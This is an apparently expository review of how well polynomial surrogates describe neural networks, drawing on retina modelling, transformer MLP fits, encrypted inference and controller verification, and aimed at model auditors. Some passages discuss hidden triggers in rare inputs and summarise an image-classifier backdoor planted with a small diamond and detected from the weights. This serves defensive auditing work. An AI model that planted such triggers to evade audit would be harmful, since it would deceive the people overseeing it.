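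| Response | Strength in white-noise networks | Contribution patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Omitted-stimulus response; earlier firing to stronger flashes; adaptation to contrast | Greatly reduced | Outside the range that white noise produced |
| Burst when a moving bar reverses; anticipation of steady motion | Reduced, only slightly for anticipation | Partly outside |
| Two responses per cycle to a reversing grating | About the same | Inside |

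An auditor could extend the radius check in the same way from a component's inputs to the network's internal activity, without knowing in advance which behaviour to look for.

Real ganglion cells can distinguish an object moving against its background from movement of the whole scene. Networks trained on jittered natural photographs, which always moved as a whole, lacked this response, although they predicted firing on held-out photographs nearly as accurately as the variability of the cells allowed. When Maheswaranathan and colleagues trained new networks on movies of swimming fish, the response appeared. They conclude that "if a stimulus does not engage a computation, the model cannot capture it".

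### Why predictions get worse

A model may do worse on new stimuli because its formula lacks necessary terms, because the neuron has changed, or because the fitting data didn't cover the new stimuli. Transfer tests often don't separate these causes.

Missing terms usually cause errors on the original stimuli too. McIntosh and colleagues found that LN models captured only a small fraction of the response to fine-grained white noise, and that adding layers to their network, up to three, improved its predictions. Changing the stimuli then changes how much the missing terms matter, as it did for the straight line fitted to x³.

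Real neurons also adapt. A retina can take seconds to tens of seconds to adjust to a change in brightness or contrast, so the same image can produce different responses at different times. Vystrčilová and colleagues attribute their results mainly to adaptation. Many ganglion cells have a surround, a ring where light has the opposite effect to light in the centre. The fitted surrounds were stronger for movies than for white noise in all four cell types. Vystrčilová and colleagues acknowledge that testing both sets of models on a third, shared stimulus would have helped separate real changes in the cells from differences in how well each stimulus reveals them.

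A circuit that never changes could produce the same pattern. Suppose a surround averages 100 pixels, each with a standard deviation of 1, and acts only when the average exceeds 0.5. In Gaussian white noise the pixels are independent, so their average has a standard deviation of 0.1 and exceeds the threshold about once in 3.5 million frames. If the pixels all brighten and dim together, their average has a standard deviation of 1 and the surround acts in 31% of frames. The fitted surround would be nearly absent in white noise and strong when the pixels vary together. The networks of Maheswaranathan and colleagues, for example, reproduced contrast adaptation with fixed weights.

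The best explanation for the missing omitted-stimulus response is poor coverage in the white-noise training data. Networks with the same architecture produced the response when trained on natural images.

An MLP with frozen weights always gives the same output for the same input vector, so only missing terms and poor coverage apply to it. A language model responds differently after different text, but that text is part of its input.

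### Fitting kernels to natural stimuli

One could instead fit the model to natural stimuli, as David and Gallant did for 72 neurons in the primary visual cortex of two macaques. They used movies that imitated what an animal sees as its eyes move over a natural scene. Neighbouring pixels in natural images are strongly correlated, so plain cross-correlation would attribute to each pixel some of its neighbours' effects. Multiplying the result by the inverse of the stimulus correlation matrix corrects for this and gives the least-squares filter.

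David and Gallant compared two models on movie segments not used for fitting. A linear filter followed by a threshold predicted 21% of the explainable variance, meaning the part of a neuron's response that repeats when the same movie repeats. The other model first replaced each image with its power at every spatial frequency, and predicted 40%. Power is a sum of squared weighted sums of pixels, so this model is a restricted quadratic followed by a threshold. Using these second-order terms nearly doubled the variance explained, but 60% of the explainable variance remained unexplained even though the fitting and test stimuli were of the same kind.

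Like transformer activations, natural stimuli leave some coefficients almost undetermined. In a least-squares fit, if one pattern of pixels has a ten-thousandth of the power of another, the error in its coefficient is about 100 times as large. David and Gallant set such coefficients to zero when the noise was too strong. This improves average predictions, but the model then ignores those patterns even in a rare image where one is strong. Lesica, Ishii and colleagues (2008) point out in *Estimating Receptive Fields from Responses to Natural Stimuli with Asymmetric Intensity Distributions* that natural brightness values are not symmetrical around their mean, which can bias the estimated filter even after a correction for correlations.

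Polynomial kernel regression solves a different problem, the enormous number of coefficients. Franz and Schölkopf attribute the limited use of Volterra and Wiener series to this number, and avoid it by never writing the coefficients out. (A "kernel" in this method is a function that compares two inputs, not a set of Volterra weights.) For training inputs x₁ to x_N, a typical model of degree p predicts:

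f(x) = Σₙ αₙ (1 + xₙ·x)ᵖ

The dot product xₙ·x multiplies corresponding entries of the two inputs and adds the results. Raising 1 + xₙ·x to the power p produces every product of up to p entries, so the sum is an ordinary polynomial of degree p. The analyst only has to find one weight αₙ per training example, by solving N linear equations. According to Franz and Schölkopf, the computation needed for estimation grows linearly with the number of inputs and doesn't depend on the degree.

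The method works with natural stimuli and makes higher degrees practical to compute. In a separate paper, Franz and Schölkopf (2006) used it to study photographs and found that interactions among pixels up to order five are important in natural images. However, large training sets become a new limit, since an hour of frames at 85 per second would require a table of about 94 billion comparisons.

Kernel regression doesn't fix poor coverage. If a pixel was zero in every training image, its value in a new image doesn't affect the dot product xₙ·x, so it doesn't affect the prediction. The fitted model is also a polynomial, so it has the usual problems with extrapolation.

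Many retina researchers have since replaced simple formulas with deep networks to gain accuracy. *Retinal processing of natural scenes* (2025) calls these networks the most successful current class of models for neural responses, but notes that their flexibility makes them harder to interpret. An auditor who replaces a network with a polynomial instead gives up accuracy for a simpler formula.

### From neurons to networks

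The size of the drop in a retina test is a poor guide to the drop an auditor should expect, because ganglion cells differ from MLPs and correlation can be high even when predictions are far off. A model that predicts exactly ten times the true firing rate has a correlation of one, but a surrogate with that error would be useless for judging whether an output exceeds a threshold.

Auditors can, however, run cleaner experiments than physiologists. A frozen network can give noise-free outputs, doesn't tire, and can process the same inputs as often as necessary. Auditors can therefore test whether a surrogate fails because it lacks necessary terms or because the data used to fit it had poor coverage. Suppose a quadratic fitted to ordinary text does badly on a new kind of input. The auditor can fit another quadratic to a large, balanced mixture of old and new inputs, then test it on fresh examples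 of both. If it is accurate on both, the original data had poor coverage. Otherwise, no quadratic fits both kinds of input well, and the auditor needs a higher degree or a different kind of model.

This experiment requires examples of the new input. Maheswaranathan and colleagues could find the missing response to moving objects because physiologists had already observed it in real retinas and had a stimulus that produced it.

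## Polynomials fitted to trained networks

An analyst who has a network's weights can calculate a polynomial surrogate from them without recording any inputs or outputs. Nora Belrose and Alice Rigg derive the formulas for MLPs with one hidden layer in *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form*. The analyst still has to choose the input distribution over which the polynomial is fitted. Belrose and Rigg use a Gaussian with the mean and covariance of the data, because it assumes as little as possible beyond those two quantities.

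### The linear fit

The MLP computes f(x) = W₂ g(W₁x + b₁) + b₂, where g is the activation function, the W's are weight matrices and the b's are constants. The slope of its best linear surrogate is the inverse of the inputs' covariance matrix multiplied by the covariance between inputs and outputs. Calculating the second factor looks hard with hundreds of inputs, but a weighted sum of Gaussian inputs is itself Gaussian. The value y that enters a hidden unit therefore has a known mean m and standard deviation s, and the unit's average output is a one-dimensional integral. For ReLU it is:

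E[ReLU(y)] = m Φ(m/s) + s φ(m/s)

Here φ is the standard Gaussian density. The covariance between the unit's output and an input xⱼ comes from Stein's lemma, a property of Gaussian variables:

Cov(g(y), xⱼ) = Cov(y, xⱼ) E[g′(y)]

The paper writes the left side as E[g(y)xⱼ], which is correct only if xⱼ has mean zero. For ReLU, the average derivative E[g′(y)] is the probability that the unit is active.

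When one combines these formulas, the inverse covariance cancels and the slope becomes:

slope = W₂ D W₁

D is a diagonal matrix that holds E[g′(y)] for each hidden unit. For a ReLU unit, this is the probability that the unit is active, so the linear surrogate keeps every unit's weights but multiplies its contribution by that probability. The contribution of a unit that fires once in 31,600 inputs, like the hidden trigger discussed earlier, is multiplied by about 0.003%.

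This method has an advantage over fitting to recorded activations, which barely constrain the polynomial in some directions. It computes the coefficients in every direction from the network's weights.

### The quadratic fit and its cost

For a quadratic surrogate, Belrose and Rigg treat each product of two inputs as an additional input and solve the same least-squares problem. They then need averages of the form E[g(X)Y₁Y₂], where X is the value entering a hidden unit and Y₁ and Y₂ are two of the network's inputs. They split each Y into a part that X predicts and a remainder:

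Y₁ = α₁ + β₁X + ε₁ and Y₂ = α₂ + β₂X + ε₂

The slope β₁ is Cov(X, Y₁)/Var(X), and α₁ is E[Y₁] − β₁E[X]. Because all the variables are jointly Gaussian, the remainders ε₁ and ε₂ are independent of X and have mean zero. When one multiplies out Y₁Y₂ and averages, every term with a single ε vanishes, which leaves:

E[g(X)Y₁Y₂] = β₁β₂ E[g(X)X²] + (α₁β₂ + α₂β₁) E[g(X)X] + (α₁α₂ + Cov(ε₁, ε₂)) E[g(X)]

Only one-dimensional integrals remain, and these have exact formulas for ReLU and GELU. The paper's equation 16 gives the last coefficient as the product α₁α₂Cov(ε₁, ε₂), but the derivation leads to the sum α₁α₂ + Cov(ε₁, ε₂). For example, if g always equals 1, and Y₁ and Y₂ are the same standard Gaussian variable, independent of X, then the average of Y₁Y₂ is 1. This matches the sum, 0 + 1, but not the product, which is 0.

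The same approach works for gated linear units, which multiply the output of an activation function by a second linear function of the input. Many current language models use these units instead of the plain MLP.

The main obstacle to fitting a quadratic is the number of terms. An image of 784 pixels has 307,720 products of two pixels, and their covariance matrix has about 95 billion entries, too many for the memory of an H100 graphics card. Solving for the coefficients takes time that grows with the sixth power of the number of inputs. If the inputs are independent standard Gaussians, however, the matrix is diagonal and the equations are easy to solve. Belrose and Rigg therefore calculated the coefficients for standard Gaussian inputs, then adjusted them by gradient descent on samples from a more realistic distribution, so the final quadratics are not in closed form, despite the paper's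 title.

If the inputs followed a single Gaussian, an analyst could avoid the large system by first changing coordinates to make the inputs standard Gaussian. That doesn't work for the mixture of Gaussians that Belrose and Rigg wanted to use.

Fitting a polynomial surrogate by gradient descent can be very slow on transformer activations, even though the problem has no false minima. Whipp (2026), in *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?*, trained a linear surrogate for the second MLP of GPT-2. After 3,000 steps it explained about 25% of the variance, while the exact least-squares solution explained 95%. An analyst who stopped there would have wrongly concluded that the MLP was strongly nonlinear.

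### Results on handwritten digits

Belrose and Rigg tested the method on a ReLU network with one hidden layer, trained on the MNIST digits. They used a mixture of ten Gaussians as the fitting distribution, each with the mean and covariance of the real images of one digit. The quadratic surrogate explained over 95% of the variance, as mentioned earlier, but they measured this on samples from the mixture, not real images. MNIST is a favourable case, because people find it hard to tell samples from such a mixture apart from real digits.

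Belrose and Rigg also fitted surrogates to copies of the network saved during training. The linear surrogate's FVU fell during the first few hundred steps, began to rise sharply between steps 500 and 1,000, and kept rising until about step 4,000. The quadratic's FVU stayed nearly constant over the same period. They interpret this as a phase in which the network learns features that are nonlinear but largely quadratic. A linear surrogate fitted early in training would therefore have described the network poorly a few thousand steps later.

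In one experiment, Belrose and Rigg used the linear surrogate to damage the network's performance. They applied a standard matrix decomposition to the surrogate's 784-by-10 coefficient matrix to get ten directions in image space, ranked by their influence on the surrogate's outputs. They then removed these directions from the test images by setting each image's component along them to zero. The network's accuracy was below 50% with four directions removed and close to chance with all ten removed, although people could still read the digits. The surrogates' accuracy fell almost in step with the network's.

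### Does this capture off-distribution behaviour?

This experiment supports only the claim that the directions the surrogate relies on also matter to the network. Belrose and Rigg conclude more broadly that their surrogates capture how the network behaves off-distribution.

They report no control with other directions. Ten random directions out of 784 would be a weak control, since removing them would take away only about 1% of an image's squared length on average. A stronger control would remove the ten directions that best separate the digits in the images themselves, calculated without the network. If that did as much damage, the result would mostly reflect the structure of the digits.

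The linear surrogate could also miss a hidden unit that matters only on rare inputs. Suppose someone adds a unit that responds only to a bright pattern in a corner of the image, where the pixels are almost always black. The surrogate multiplies this unit's weights by its tiny probability of being active, so the ten directions hardly change. The experiment would give nearly the same accuracies as before, even though the altered network would misclassify every image with the pattern.

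Similar accuracy also does not imply similar outputs. Once all ten directions are removed, the linear surrogate gives every image the same label, because its coefficients are zero in all the remaining directions. Its accuracy is then necessarily about 10%, but a network can reach 10% in many ways. For example, if the surrogate labelled every image a 1 and the network labelled every image an 8, they would have about the same accuracy but disagree on every image.

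A direct test would take images chosen without using the surrogate, such as rotated digits or letters, and compare the surrogate's output with the network's on each one. Belrose and Rigg report no such test.

A surrogate can miss something important even on familiar data. *Faithful to What?* (2025) describes a linear surrogate for a network that predicts medical insurance costs. The surrogate matched the network with a score of about 0.92, where 1 is a perfect match, but underperformed at predicting the actual costs.

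### Taylor expansions and constrained weights

*NN2Poly* (Morala, Cifuentes and colleagues, 2021) converts a multilayer network into a polynomial. It replaces each activation function with its Taylor expansion at zero, multiplies out the result, and passes it to the next layer. The degree multiplies from layer to layer, so the method discards terms above a chosen maximum degree, typically two or three.

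Nothing in ordinary training keeps the values entering a hidden unit close enough to zero for this expansion to be accurate. Morala and colleagues therefore scale the inputs to lie between −1 and 1 and force the absolute weights of each hidden unit to add up to one. The value entering a unit then satisfies:

|Σ wᵢxᵢ| ≤ Σ |wᵢ| = 1

With an activation function such as tanh, which maps the interval from −1 to 1 into itself, the same argument applies at every layer. All values stay well inside tanh's radius of convergence of about 1.57.

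Morala and colleagues trained two networks, one with the constraint and one without, on data generated from the formula 4x₁ − 3x₂x₃ plus a little noise. Each had three hidden layers of 100 tanh units. A polynomial of degree three closely matched the predictions of the constrained network but not those of the unconstrained one, where the values entering the hidden units became more spread out in deeper layers. The constrained network learned more slowly. Morala, Cifuentes and colleagues (2024) state in *nn2poly*, a later paper on their software, that the constraints have to be in place during training. An auditor who receives a finished model therefore can't add them without changing it.

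Morala and colleagues' test on real forestry data also shows that raising the degree can make a polynomial less accurate. The network classified patches of land into seven forest types using 54 variables. A linear polynomial chose the same type as the network for 99.3% of the test patches, while a cubic did so for only 95.3%. The cubic's mean squared error was between 4 and 12 times the quadratic's, depending on the forest type. They explain that a higher Taylor order can widen the accurate range but makes the error grow faster outside it. The linear polynomial's success also means that this network was nearly linear, so it was an easy case.

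*Rationally Linearized MLPs* (2026) deals with the growth of polynomials by adding rational terms, ratios of polynomials that can stay bounded for large inputs. For standard activation functions, these terms reduced the approximation error by a factor of 10 to 100 at the same polynomial degree. But a bounded prediction can still be wrong, and the paper's error guarantee applies only to a fixed interval.

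### Fits to transformer blocks

The digit network has a single hidden layer and well-behaved inputs, so it gives little idea of what to expect from a language model. Whipp measured linear surrogates on the real activations of three small language models, GPT-2, Pythia-160m and llama-160m. Each has 12 blocks and represents a token with 768 numbers. Whipp recorded each block's activations on about 15,000 tokens of Wikipedia text, fitted the surrogate by exact least squares, and tested it on held-out tokens. The table gives the FVU for each block, numbered from zero.

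| Block | GPT-2 | Pythia-160m | llama-160m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21% | 8% | 4% |
| 1 | 5% | 55% | 53% |
| 2 | 0.4% | 34% | 41% |
| 3 | 35% | 4% | 2% |
| 4 | 42% | 28% | 61% |
| 5 | 60% | 26% | 63% |
| 6 | 70% | 29% | 58% |
| 7 | 75% | 22% | 56% |
| 8 | 78% | 18% | 50% |
| 9 | 73% | 16% | 50% |
| 10 | 33% | 14% | 44% |
| 11 | 29% | 1% | 10% |

GPT-2 and Pythia-160m are the same size and both use GELU, yet their most linear blocks are in different places. An auditor therefore can't tell from the architecture which blocks a linear surrogate will fit. In two blocks of TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion parameters, the linear surrogate left 93% to 96% of the variance unexplained.

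Whipp then added 16 quadratic terms, each the product of two linear functions of the input. The typical improvement was less than one percentage point of variance. The largest was in block 2 of Pythia-160m, where the FVU fell from 34% to about 21%. These small gains are limited evidence against quadratics, because the added terms had only about 38,000 coefficients, while a general quadratic with 768 inputs and 768 outputs has about 227 million. Whipp notes that more products (a higher rank) might recover more.

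In *The Discrete Charm of the MLP*, Balogh (2026) subtracted the best linear fit from the output of each MLP in GPT-2, then fitted polynomials of degree two to seven to the residual, using the 50 directions in which the inputs vary most. On the 10% of tokens where the linear fit was worst, the polynomials explained at most 6% of the residual in layer 9 and 26% in layer 11. Grouping similar tokens and fitting each group separately didn't help.

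A shortage of data may explain part of this failure. A general cubic in 50 variables has 23,426 coefficients per output, and a tenth of Balogh's 100,000 tokens leaves only about 7,000 for fitting. In layer 9 the higher degrees did worse on held-out tokens, which Balogh attributes to overfitting. But a quadratic, with only 1,326 coefficients per output, also did badly.

Balogh's explanation is that the MLP works partly as a set of switches. Among the 25% of tokens where the MLP is closest to linear, one hidden unit in the last layer is active for 0.4%. Among the 5% where the MLP is furthest from linear, that unit is active for 81%. Seven other units show the opposite pattern. When all seven are off, the MLP's output is 2.8 times as large as when all are on. The rare-threshold example showed that a low-degree polynomial approximates a switch poorly, and in GPT-2 this switching happens on ordinary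 text.

### When a good score hides a bad fit

GPT-2's block 2 has the lowest FVU in the table, at 0.4%, almost entirely because the surrogate predicts one direction with enormous variance very well. When Whipp scored each of the 768 outputs separately, the surrogate left 84% of the variance unexplained for the median output. An auditor would therefore learn very little about any particular output from the overall score.

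A low FVU doesn't guarantee that the surrogate works inside the model either. Whipp replaced one MLP at a time and measured the change in perplexity, which expresses a model's uncertainty about the next token as a number of equally likely options. Replacing block 0 of llama-160m with a surrogate whose FVU was 4% raised perplexity by 76 from a baseline of about 41, while the same replacement in GPT-2, with an FVU of 21%, raised it by only 2.6. Adding the 16 quadratic products in llama's block 0 cut the increase from 76 to 43, although it improved the explained variance by only 0.2 percentage points. Later layers evidently depend on parts of the signal that account for very little of its variance.

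Results in larger models are just as uneven. *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted*, also by Balogh, reports that a linear surrogate for the best layer of GPT-2 Large raised perplexity by 0.38%, while one for the first layer of Pythia-2.8B raised it by 513%. A small share of tokens causes most of the harm, and these tokens are hard to predict. In one set of Wikipedia articles, Balogh listed 221 tokens for which a linear surrogate in one layer of GPT-2 Medium was clearly harmful. Of the 149 that occurred often enough in other Wikipedia articles to retest, only 47 were still on the harmful side of the threshold. A classifier given the full activation vector did only slightly better than guessing. An auditor therefore can't make a list of risky words and trust the surrogate on the rest.

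None of these results show how well a surrogate fitted to one text predicts the network's behavior on another. Whipp repeated the measurements on *Moby-Dick* and a book of mathematical puzzles, refitting the surrogates to each text, and found similar scores, with an average change of 3 to 7 percentage points. This shows that the same blocks are close to linear on different kinds of English prose, but the coefficients could still differ between texts, as they did for the straight line fitted to x³.

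### Layers that are already quadratic

The difficulties above come from replacing an activation function with a polynomial. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, avoid them by training models with bilinear layers, which have no activation function. Such a layer computes:

h(x) = P((Wx) ⊙ (Vx))

Here ⊙ denotes entry-by-entry multiplication of the two vectors, and P, W and V are weight matrices. The layer is exactly quadratic, so its polynomial form requires no fitting distribution and has no approximation error on any input. Pearce and colleagues report that language models with these layers do better than ReLU models and slightly worse than models with SwiGLU, the gated unit common in current systems.

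The exact quadratic is also easy to simplify. For any chosen output, one can write it as:

output = Σ λᵢ (vᵢ · x)²

The vectors vᵢ, called eigenvectors, are perpendicular directions of length one, and each eigenvalue λᵢ gives the strength of its direction. If an auditor drops only terms whose eigenvalues have magnitude at most τ, the error is at most τ times the squared length of x. With 768 normalised inputs this bound is 768τ, and it holds even when an adversary chooses the inputs. Pearce and colleagues suggest that weight-based analysis could lead to such guarantees, but they do not prove one.

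Pearce and colleagues also found a weakness to rare inputs by reading the weights. In a digit classifier trained without measures against overfitting, some eigenvectors put weight on pixels at the outer edge of the image, which are active in fewer than 1% of the images. They built a pattern from one eigenvector without running the model, restricted it to these pixels, and added it to the images. This reduced accuracy more than adding randomly rearranged versions of the pattern did. The experiment is better evidence about off-distribution behaviour than the MNIST experiment of Belrose and Rigg, because it includes a control and uses pixels that are rarely active in the training data.

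In a language model, though, exact polynomial layers don't make the whole model a simple polynomial. Softmax and normalisation are not polynomial. Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, replace softmax with the product of two sets of attention scores. Each score is quadratic, so the product has degree four, and multiplying it by the information passed between tokens raises the degree to five. A bilinear MLP on top doubles this to ten, and two such blocks reach degree 100. Depth also makes individual outputs harder to interpret. In deeper models, Pearce and colleagues needed sparse autoencoders to choose meaningful output directions. These are separate networks that break activations into features, and they depend on a data set.

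Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues show that, for such models, the weights alone are enough to compute the similarity between two models' outputs, averaged over standard Gaussian inputs. As a test, they trained an image classifier for house numbers, then gave it a backdoor by putting a small black diamond on 10% of the training images and labelling those images 9. The weight-based score detected the change, which comparisons on clean images missed, and traced it to the output for the digit 9.

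An auditor would need a clean copy of the model to make this comparison. A score of exactly one means that the two models compute the same function on every input, up to a positive scale factor. A score just below one doesn't show that they agree closely on every input, because the score is an average, like the FVU. The earlier bound on polynomial errors applies to these models, but its factor of 3ᵈ is already about 59,000 at degree ten.

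### Equivalence on average

Some theorems seem to prove that certain transformers are equivalent to low-degree polynomials. In Demir and Doğan (2025), in *Asymptotic Study of In-Context Learning with Random Transformers Through Equivalent Models*, the model receives a series of example inputs with their answers and has to predict the answer for a new input. It has attention without softmax, followed by an MLP whose first layer has fixed random weights. As the size of the model and the amount of data grow together, its average squared prediction error approaches that of a second model, in which the activation function g becomes:

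ĝ(x) = the Hermite expansion of g up to degree r + c z

Here z is a standard Gaussian random number, and c is chosen so that ĝ and g have the same mean square. Random noise thus replaces the part of the activation function that the polynomial misses. For ReLU with r = 2, c is about 0.11. At x = 6, where ReLU gives 6, the replacement gives 10.4 plus or minus about 0.1. Demir and Doğan define equivalence as equal average error, and their simulations confirm equivalence in that sense. The theorem doesn't imply that the two models give similar answers to any particular prompt.

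Haris, Zhang and Yoshida (2026), in *Noise Stability of Transformer Models*, use another average to estimate how much of a trained model's behaviour is low-degree. They take a standard Gaussian input X and a noisy copy Y = ρX + √(1 − ρ²) Z, where Z is fresh noise and ρ is between 0 and 1. The noise stability of a function f is the average of f(X)f(Y). If w_k is the part of f's mean square that comes from Hermite terms of degree k, then:

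E[f(X)f(Y)] = Σ ρᵏ w_k

Noise shrinks high-degree terms the most. With ρ = 0.9, a degree-1 term keeps 90% of its weight and a degree-15 term keeps 21%. Therefore, if the stability falls short of the full mean square by a fraction δ, at most δ/(1 − ρᵀ) of the weight is at degree T or above. (The corresponding lemma in the paper has a logarithm to base 1/ρ where the base should be ρ.) With ρ = 0.9 and a shortfall of 1%, at most about 1.3% of the weight is at degree 15 or above.

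Haris and colleagues used this method to bound the share of weight at degree 15 or above in four language models. The upper bounds are 0.0005 for GPT-2, 0.016 for Gemma, and 0.02 for both BERT and RoBERTa. Most of the weight could still lie at degrees 4 to 14, which a cubic surrogate cannot represent. The averages are also over Gaussian inputs, whereas a language model's actual inputs come from text. Even GPT-2's bound allows for a hidden trigger that, once in 200,000 inputs, adds 10 to an output with a mean square of one.

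## Polynomial replacements confined to a stated input range

A surrogate's average error is a poor guide to its error on any single input. Two engineering fields, running networks on encrypted data and verifying networks that control machines, replace a working network with a polynomial and have to rely on every output. Both therefore state a range of inputs in advance and limit the largest error within it.

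### Computing on encrypted data

Homomorphic encryption lets a server compute on data that it can't read. For example, a hospital could encrypt a patient's record, send it to a company that runs a diagnostic model, and decrypt the answer. CKKS, the most common scheme for neural networks, can add and multiply encrypted numbers but can't directly compare or divide them. Matrix multiplication therefore works as usual, but activation functions, softmax and normalisation need polynomial replacements.

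An engineer typically chooses an interval and runs the Remez algorithm, which finds the polynomial of a given degree with the smallest maximum error on that interval. *Degree-Constrained Interval Optimization for Minimax Polynomial Approximation in Homomorphic Encryption* (2026) warns that the polynomial can be arbitrarily far from the original function outside the interval. The degree needed for a fixed error can grow in proportion to the interval's width. Higher degrees make encrypted computation slower, so engineers prefer narrow intervals.

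A polynomial can push values out of its own interval. On the interval from −5 to 5, the quadratic with the smallest maximum error for ReLU is:

0.3125 + 0.5x + 0.1x²

Suppose each layer of a network applies this function and passes the result straight to the next layer. ReLU would leave an input of 5 unchanged at every layer, but the quadratic turns it into 5.31 after one layer, which is outside the interval, 10.5 after five and about 527,000 after ten. Every input between 4.27 and 5 starts inside the interval but eventually grows in the same way. A quadratic in each of L layers gives a polynomial of degree 2ᴸ, so ten layers give degree 1,024.

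### Escaping activations

Garimella, Jha and Reagen (2021), in *Sisyphus*, named this problem "escaping activations" and tested several remedies on image classifiers. In one experiment, they replaced every ReLU in a trained network with the same polynomial. They searched for the degree (from two to nine) and the interval that gave the best accuracy on the training images.

In another experiment, they built a copy of each network with x² in place of ReLU. They trained the copy one layer at a time to imitate the original's intermediate values, then trained it further on the images. They also rescaled the values entering each x² towards a fixed range. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. The main figures count images on which the calculation overflowed as errors, and the figures in brackets exclude those images.

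| Network | Original with ReLU | Polynomial inserted, no retraining | x² with retraining and rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 85.5% | 1.3% (71.1%) | 79.3% |
| VGG11 | 90.5% | 8.5% (82.8%) | 82.9% |
| VGG16 | 92.8% | 13.3% (87.6%) | 82.3% (82.6%) |
| ResNet18 | 93.2% | 13.6% | 83.6% (85.7%) |
| ResNet32 | 91.7% | 90.5% (90.6%) | 56.9% (71.8%) |

The two figures for VGG16 without retraining imply that about 85% of the images overflowed. On the rest, the polynomial network was nearly as accurate as the original. ResNet32 is the deepest network in the table but lost only about one percentage point of accuracy without retraining, so depth alone doesn't determine whether values leave the input range.

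Rescaling worked during training, when Garimella and colleagues could use the actual largest and smallest values in each layer. At test time they used stored averages instead, and some values again fell outside the range. Calculating the true maximum would prevent this, but that requires comparing numbers, and a method that could do so on encrypted data could also compute ReLU directly.

Later training methods were more successful. *Fast and Private Inference of Deep Neural Networks by Co-designing Activation Functions* (2023) reports accurate deep networks with polynomial activations in which no values escaped the approximation range. However, *PAPER* (2025), a study of encrypted image classifiers, points out that encrypted arithmetic has limited precision, and that rounding the coefficients can noticeably change a polynomial even inside its interval.

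### Polynomial transformers

Transformers are harder to convert because of softmax and normalisation. In *Converting Transformers to Polynomial Form for Secure Inference Over Homomorphic Encryption*, Zimerman, Baruch and colleagues (2023) first changed the architecture by replacing softmax with an ordinary activation function applied to each attention score and dividing the result by a factor that depends on text length. They then trained the new model from scratch.

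Normalisation was still a problem because it divides by the square root of a variance. In the models Zimerman and colleagues had trained, this variance ranged from 1 to a billion, which is far too wide for a practical polynomial. Before inserting the polynomials, they therefore trained the model further with a penalty on large variances and on extreme inputs to the activation functions. In the run they plotted, the largest variance fell from about 3,300 to 300, and the range of activation inputs shrank from 70 to 20.

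In a 12-layer language model, perplexity rose from 16.89 with a standard transformer to 18.91 with the polynomial version. Most of the increase, 1.76, came from the final step of inserting the polynomials. The tests used ordinary held-out text, and Zimerman and colleagues left performance on off-distribution inputs to future work.

An auditor can't simply audit such a model in place of the original. The replacement has a different attention mechanism and different weights, so similar perplexity doesn't imply similar behaviour on rare inputs. A penalty on extreme activations might also remove the mechanism the auditor was looking for.

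A more recent conversion avoids retraining. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) built Themis, a system that runs the 32-layer language model Llama-3-8B on encrypted text, starting from the model's public weights. They changed the coordinates of the model's internal vectors to spread out unusually large entries, and adjusted the neighbouring weights to compensate, so that the model still computed the same function. They then recorded the inputs to each nonlinear function on sample text and set the intervals, generally by multiplying the observed extremes by 1.2.

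For softmax, the method divides the attention scores by a power of two, which makes the exponential easier to approximate. It then undoes the division by repeatedly squaring the resulting weights and rescaling them to add up to one. Without encryption, the polynomial version had a perplexity of 12.79 on about 1,000 tokens, compared with 12.67 for the original.

This close match required high-degree polynomials. Those for SiLU, an activation function similar to GELU, have an average degree of 23, and those for normalisation have average degrees above 200. If every layer had a SiLU polynomial of degree 23, the SiLU polynomials alone would give the whole model a degree above 10⁴³. Such a model can run on encrypted data, but it lacks the easy algebra that makes low-order surrogates attractive.

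### When a measured range is too narrow

Fan and colleagues acknowledge that their intervals carry no guarantee. They compared activation sizes on two collections of text and found that the 99th percentiles usually matched. But a 99th percentile gives almost no information about a value that occurs once in a million tokens.

Some methods give unusual values less weight. *PRISM* (2025), a system for encrypted image classification, uses the interval from −7 to 7 because about 99.7% of activations fell between −3 and 3. It weights the fit towards the parts of the interval that matter most for ordinary images. An auditor studying rare inputs would need different weights.

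In *Encrypted Neural Networks without Overflows*, Kern, Manino and colleagues (2026) tested how easily inputs escape measured ranges. They set the ranges for a digit classifier using MNIST images, then gave it digits from another collection, USPS. Of the unmodified USPS images, 5.18% took at least one value out of range. Small rotations, shifts and added noise, chosen to push values out of range, raised this to 12.3%.

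Kern and colleagues tested a larger photograph classifier on a new set of similar photographs, and no image caused an escape. They then searched for rotations of up to 17 degrees and slight pixel noise that would cause one, and succeeded for 46.7% of the images. An auditor who relied on the first test would have concluded that the ranges were wide enough.

They ran this search on the original network because optimising through the polynomial version was numerically unstable. The two networks have nearly the same internal values until a value leaves its range, so an input that produces an extreme value in the original usually produces one in the polynomial version too. An auditor could use the same method to find inputs for which a surrogate is invalid.

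### Polynomials with a proven error bound

Engineers who verify neural controllers prove a limit on the polynomial's error rather than measure it. A neural controller is a network that steers a physical system such as a drone. At regular intervals it reads the system's state, which may include positions, speeds and angles, and sets the controls. Engineers want to prove that the system stays safe, or reaches its goal, from every starting state in a given region.

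Knowing only the range of the controller's outputs isn't enough, because the engineer also needs to know which output goes with which state. A polynomial keeps this connection. The method of Huang, Fan and colleagues (2019), in *ReachNN*, uses Bernstein polynomials, which an analyst constructs from a function's values on a regular grid. For one input between 0 and 1 and degree n, the formula is:

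B(x) = Σ f(k/n) × (n choose k) × xᵏ(1 − x)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, for k from 0 to n

The degree-n Bernstein polynomial is a weighted average of the activation function's values at n + 1 evenly spaced points, with more weight on points near x. It works for any continuous activation and doesn't involve a fitting distribution.

The error bound uses a Lipschitz constant, a number L such that moving the input by a distance r changes the output by at most Lr. For a box with m inputs whose longest side is w, and a polynomial of degree dⱼ in input j, Huang and colleagues show that:

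error ≤ (L/2) × w × √(1/d₁ + … + 1/dₘ)

For ReLU on the interval from −1 to 1 with degree two, the grid points are −1, 0 and 1. ReLU equals 0, 0 and 1 at these points, so the formula gives the polynomial (x + 1)²/4. With L = 1 and w = 2, the error bound is about 0.71. The largest actual error is 0.25, at x = 0.

Dividing the box into small cells and measuring the error at the centre of each one gives a tighter bound. The error elsewhere in a cell can't exceed this measurement by more than the Lipschitz constant L times the cell's diagonal. In the ReLU example, 100 cells give a bound of 0.265. Unlike ordinary testing, this method also covers all the inputs between the tested points.

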